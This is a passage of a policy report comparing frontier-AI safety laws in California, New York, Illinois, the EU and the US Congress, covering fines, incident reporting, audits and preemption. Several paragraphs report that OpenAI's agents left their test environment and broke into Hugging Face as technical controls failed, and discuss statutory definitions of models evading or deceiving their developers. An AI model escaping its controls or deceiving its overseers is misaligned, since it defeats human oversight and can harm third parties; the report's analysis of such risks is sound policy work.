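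Fines also fell. Under SB 1047, a company could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train its model for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, those maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. A fine that small would hardly affect such a company's decisions, so the law depends much more on embarrassment.

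SB 53's new whistleblower protection is also narrower than the one proposed in SB 1047, which would have covered every employee, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who assess critical harms. SB 53 covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who reported that the company had broken SB 53.

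Legislators also added requirements that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and their frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. As a result, SB 53 was one of the few laws that addressed unreleased models when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten months later.

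The law's wording also helps explain why both believers in extreme AI risk and doubters could support it. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". That is the believers' central fear, but the harm required is closer to a bad industrial accident than to extinction. In its findings, the legislature says only that "there is concern" about such capabilities, without saying whose concern it is or how likely the danger is.

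### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered. The act also applied to smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million, because such models can have much the same abilities. But the audit clause had already been dropped.

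According to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025), the technology industry then lobbied Hochul, who proposed changes to scale the RAISE Act back. In December 2025 she agreed to sign the original bill, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

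The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that follows California's law, often word for word. It removed the ban on risky deployment and the clause on smaller models trained from larger ones. It also cut fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The revenue threshold is the same as California's.

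New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as a marked departure from California's law. But the amendments also changed what counts as an incident, which may matter more than the deadline. The original version included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law, like California's, mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

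The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the definition matters, since a developer has to report quickly only if the definition covers what happened. As far as anyone knows, the break-in injured nobody and did much less than $1 billion of damage, so under the amended wording, a duty to report would have depended on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI. Lawyers could argue about that for months. The original wording would clearly have covered the break-in, because agents left their test environment and technical controls failed. It might also have covered the warning signs that a team at OpenAI saw in late May.

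Hochul was right that "unreasonable risk" is vague, especially when nobody has a reliable list of the ways frontier models fail. But the vagueness does not explain why the fines fell by 90%, because a precise law can also carry a large fine.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise large frontier developers, who will pay its costs. The office may write further rules on reporting and publication without new legislation. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts rather than safety. The office publishes a list of those who have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office's power to make rules is much more important than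 this penalty, which is trivial for the richest companies.

Nothing in this sequence suggests that Hochul or the legislators changed their estimate of the danger between June and December. But by December the industry had lobbied the governor, and California had passed a law that companies could point to as a model. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several important provisions of the original bill survived. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* calls RAISE the first major state AI bill to pass despite a new White House order against state AI laws. Hochul's decision to sign it despite that order counts against the idea that politicians simply do what the industry asks.

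### Audits in Illinois

Audit requirements had failed in both states, even though audits are among the measures on which doubters and believers agree most clearly. Illinois adopted them in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

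Most of the Illinois act follows the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template with the same definitions and thresholds. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in immediate danger. The act adds a requirement that frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant obligation with no equivalent in either state.

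The audit duty does not start until 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day, while most of the act applies a year earlier. The delay gives auditors time to learn the work, but some forecasters expect AI to be better than the best human researchers by the time of the first compulsory audit. Anyone who holds that forecast has reason to think the date dangerously late, while someone who expects decades of gradual change will find it sensible.

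A compliance audit can show whether a company runs the tests it promised, but a company with an undemanding framework can still pass. The 2025 joint text in *Asterisk* called for more ambitious audits, in which auditors examine the models themselves. Illinois has therefore enacted only part of the auditing that the two camps agreed on.

The unanimous vote in the House is strong evidence against a purely partisan explanation, at least in Illinois. The summer's break-ins can't explain the act either, because Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The companies' position is a more plausible explanation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three similar laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, built by states adopting matching rules, which the company calls "reverse federalism".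 A company that expects regulation anyway saves money if every state requires the same documents, and adding an audit to a familiar template may have seemed acceptable.

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, made a case that did not depend on forecasts of extreme risk. According to the Daily Herald, he said that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, without banning them or leaving them alone. He also said that the harms in question were not theoretical, which is a premise of people who believe the forecasts, but most doubters could accept his argument for safeguards.

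### The European code of practice

The European Union started with an existing law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice with the help of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the safety section.

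The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, developers had to assess only four. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks they could consider, and automated research was no longer a separate category. Civil society groups protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional. The final code, in July 2025, kept the same four but also requires developers to look for others.

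Industry pressure alone does not explain this change, since companies would have saved far more by removing the four expensive risks that remained. A division between kinds of expertise is a better explanation, because discrimination usually depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and other parts of the AI Act cover those uses. Still, the people who cared most about present harms had supported a common text and then saw their concern moved to an appendix. Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru had warned of this in 2023.

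The final code is stricter than the American state laws in several ways. Developers must have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Developers also have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and up to 15 for other serious harm.

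Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show more simply that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the act. LeCun was still its chief scientist, and his doubts about the forecasts could explain the refusal, but the company's interest in publishing its models could explain it equally well. Signing is also little evidence of what a company believes, since Mistral signed after it had joined dozens of European companies that July in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the act.

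The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

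Some lawyers argue that those investigations can't cover tests of unreleased models, because the act exempts research. If they are right, the EU, which has the largest fines, can't impose them for the incidents that worried people most. California's law does cover internal use, but its fines are tiny. The table sets out the main differences.

| Text | Whom it covers | Main duties | Incident reports | Maximum fine |
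|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, where harm or an imminent threat results |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and internal use, protect some whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
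| RAISE, New York, as passed in 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and some smaller models trained from them | Safety protocol, yearly review, no deployment at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | Framework and reports as in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with a new state office | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
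| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, use outside evaluators with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

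### The fight over preemption in Washington

Congress could pass a law that overrides three of the measures in the table. The House of Representatives voted for something close to that in May 2025, when it put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The opponents of the ten-year ban on state AI laws had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who saw the ban as an attack on states' rights. Parents' groups wanted to keep laws on chatbots and children. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about its effect on her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. Dario Amodei, who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, called the ban far too blunt when AI was changing so fast, while Andrew Ng, who does not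 take that risk seriously, supported it.

The alliance was so broad because the ban covered every state AI law and therefore angered everyone who cared about any of them. A bill weakening a single law would have angered only the people who cared about that one. The opponents also didn't have to agree on a replacement, only to vote no. But their range of concerns made them poor partners for writing a national law, since protections for a musician's voice and rules for a model's weights require entirely different clauses.

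Republican lawmakers tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed again. Donald Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) observed that California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning. Some of the resistance came from his own party. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked the White House over possible federal preemption,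 according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

The next attempt to limit state AI laws offered federal rules in return. On 4 June 2026, eight days after the vote in Illinois, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists its main provisions for frontier models as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. These are close to the measures that both doubters and believers in extreme AI risk support. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), auditors would have examined the leading companies twice a year, more often than Illinois will require. The draft would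 also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

Unions and consumer advocates objected at once, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry groups among the opponents too. The draft contained most of the agreed measures, but it had less support than those measures might suggest because it would also override existing state laws.

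Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It narrowed the preemption, strengthened the audits and proposed a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would receive the incident reports. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement on the site Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had also doubted the first version but, in another statement on the site, called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing the narrower preemption and stronger audits as reasons for confidence.

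The revision could change legislators' votes without teaching them anything new about AI. A legislator who values the June draft's federal audits less than the state laws it would suspend would vote no, but would vote yes if a narrower clause suspended only state laws they value less than the audits. Purser's and Public Knowledge's reactions fit this explanation. But the Hugging Face attack may have persuaded some people who would otherwise have held out for more. OpenAI admitted its role in the attack at about the time the bill appeared, and supporters warned that Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

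The word "patchwork" came up often in this debate. Representative Peters, who supported the FRONTIER Act, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases. The patchwork for frontier models is rather small so far, since three states have nearly identical laws. Those states also use preemption themselves, apparently to keep rules uniform within their borders. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of AI to the state.

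In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported. In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, which many doubters consider excessive. But the draft also included the uniform national rules that companies opposed to strict regulation have wanted for years, so senators could support it because they feared a catastrophe or because they disliked California's regulators.

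Differing forecasts help explain the argument over whether governments should be able to block models, because the case for that power depends on how much damage a dangerous model could do. They explain the argument over preemption poorly. Amodei and DeSantis were both unhappy with federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, although only Amodei runs a company whose staff talk about extinction. People's positions on preemption depended much more on which government they trusted and which existing laws they wanted to keep.

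As of early December 2026, none of these federal proposals has become law. Any bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the newly elected Congress. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.
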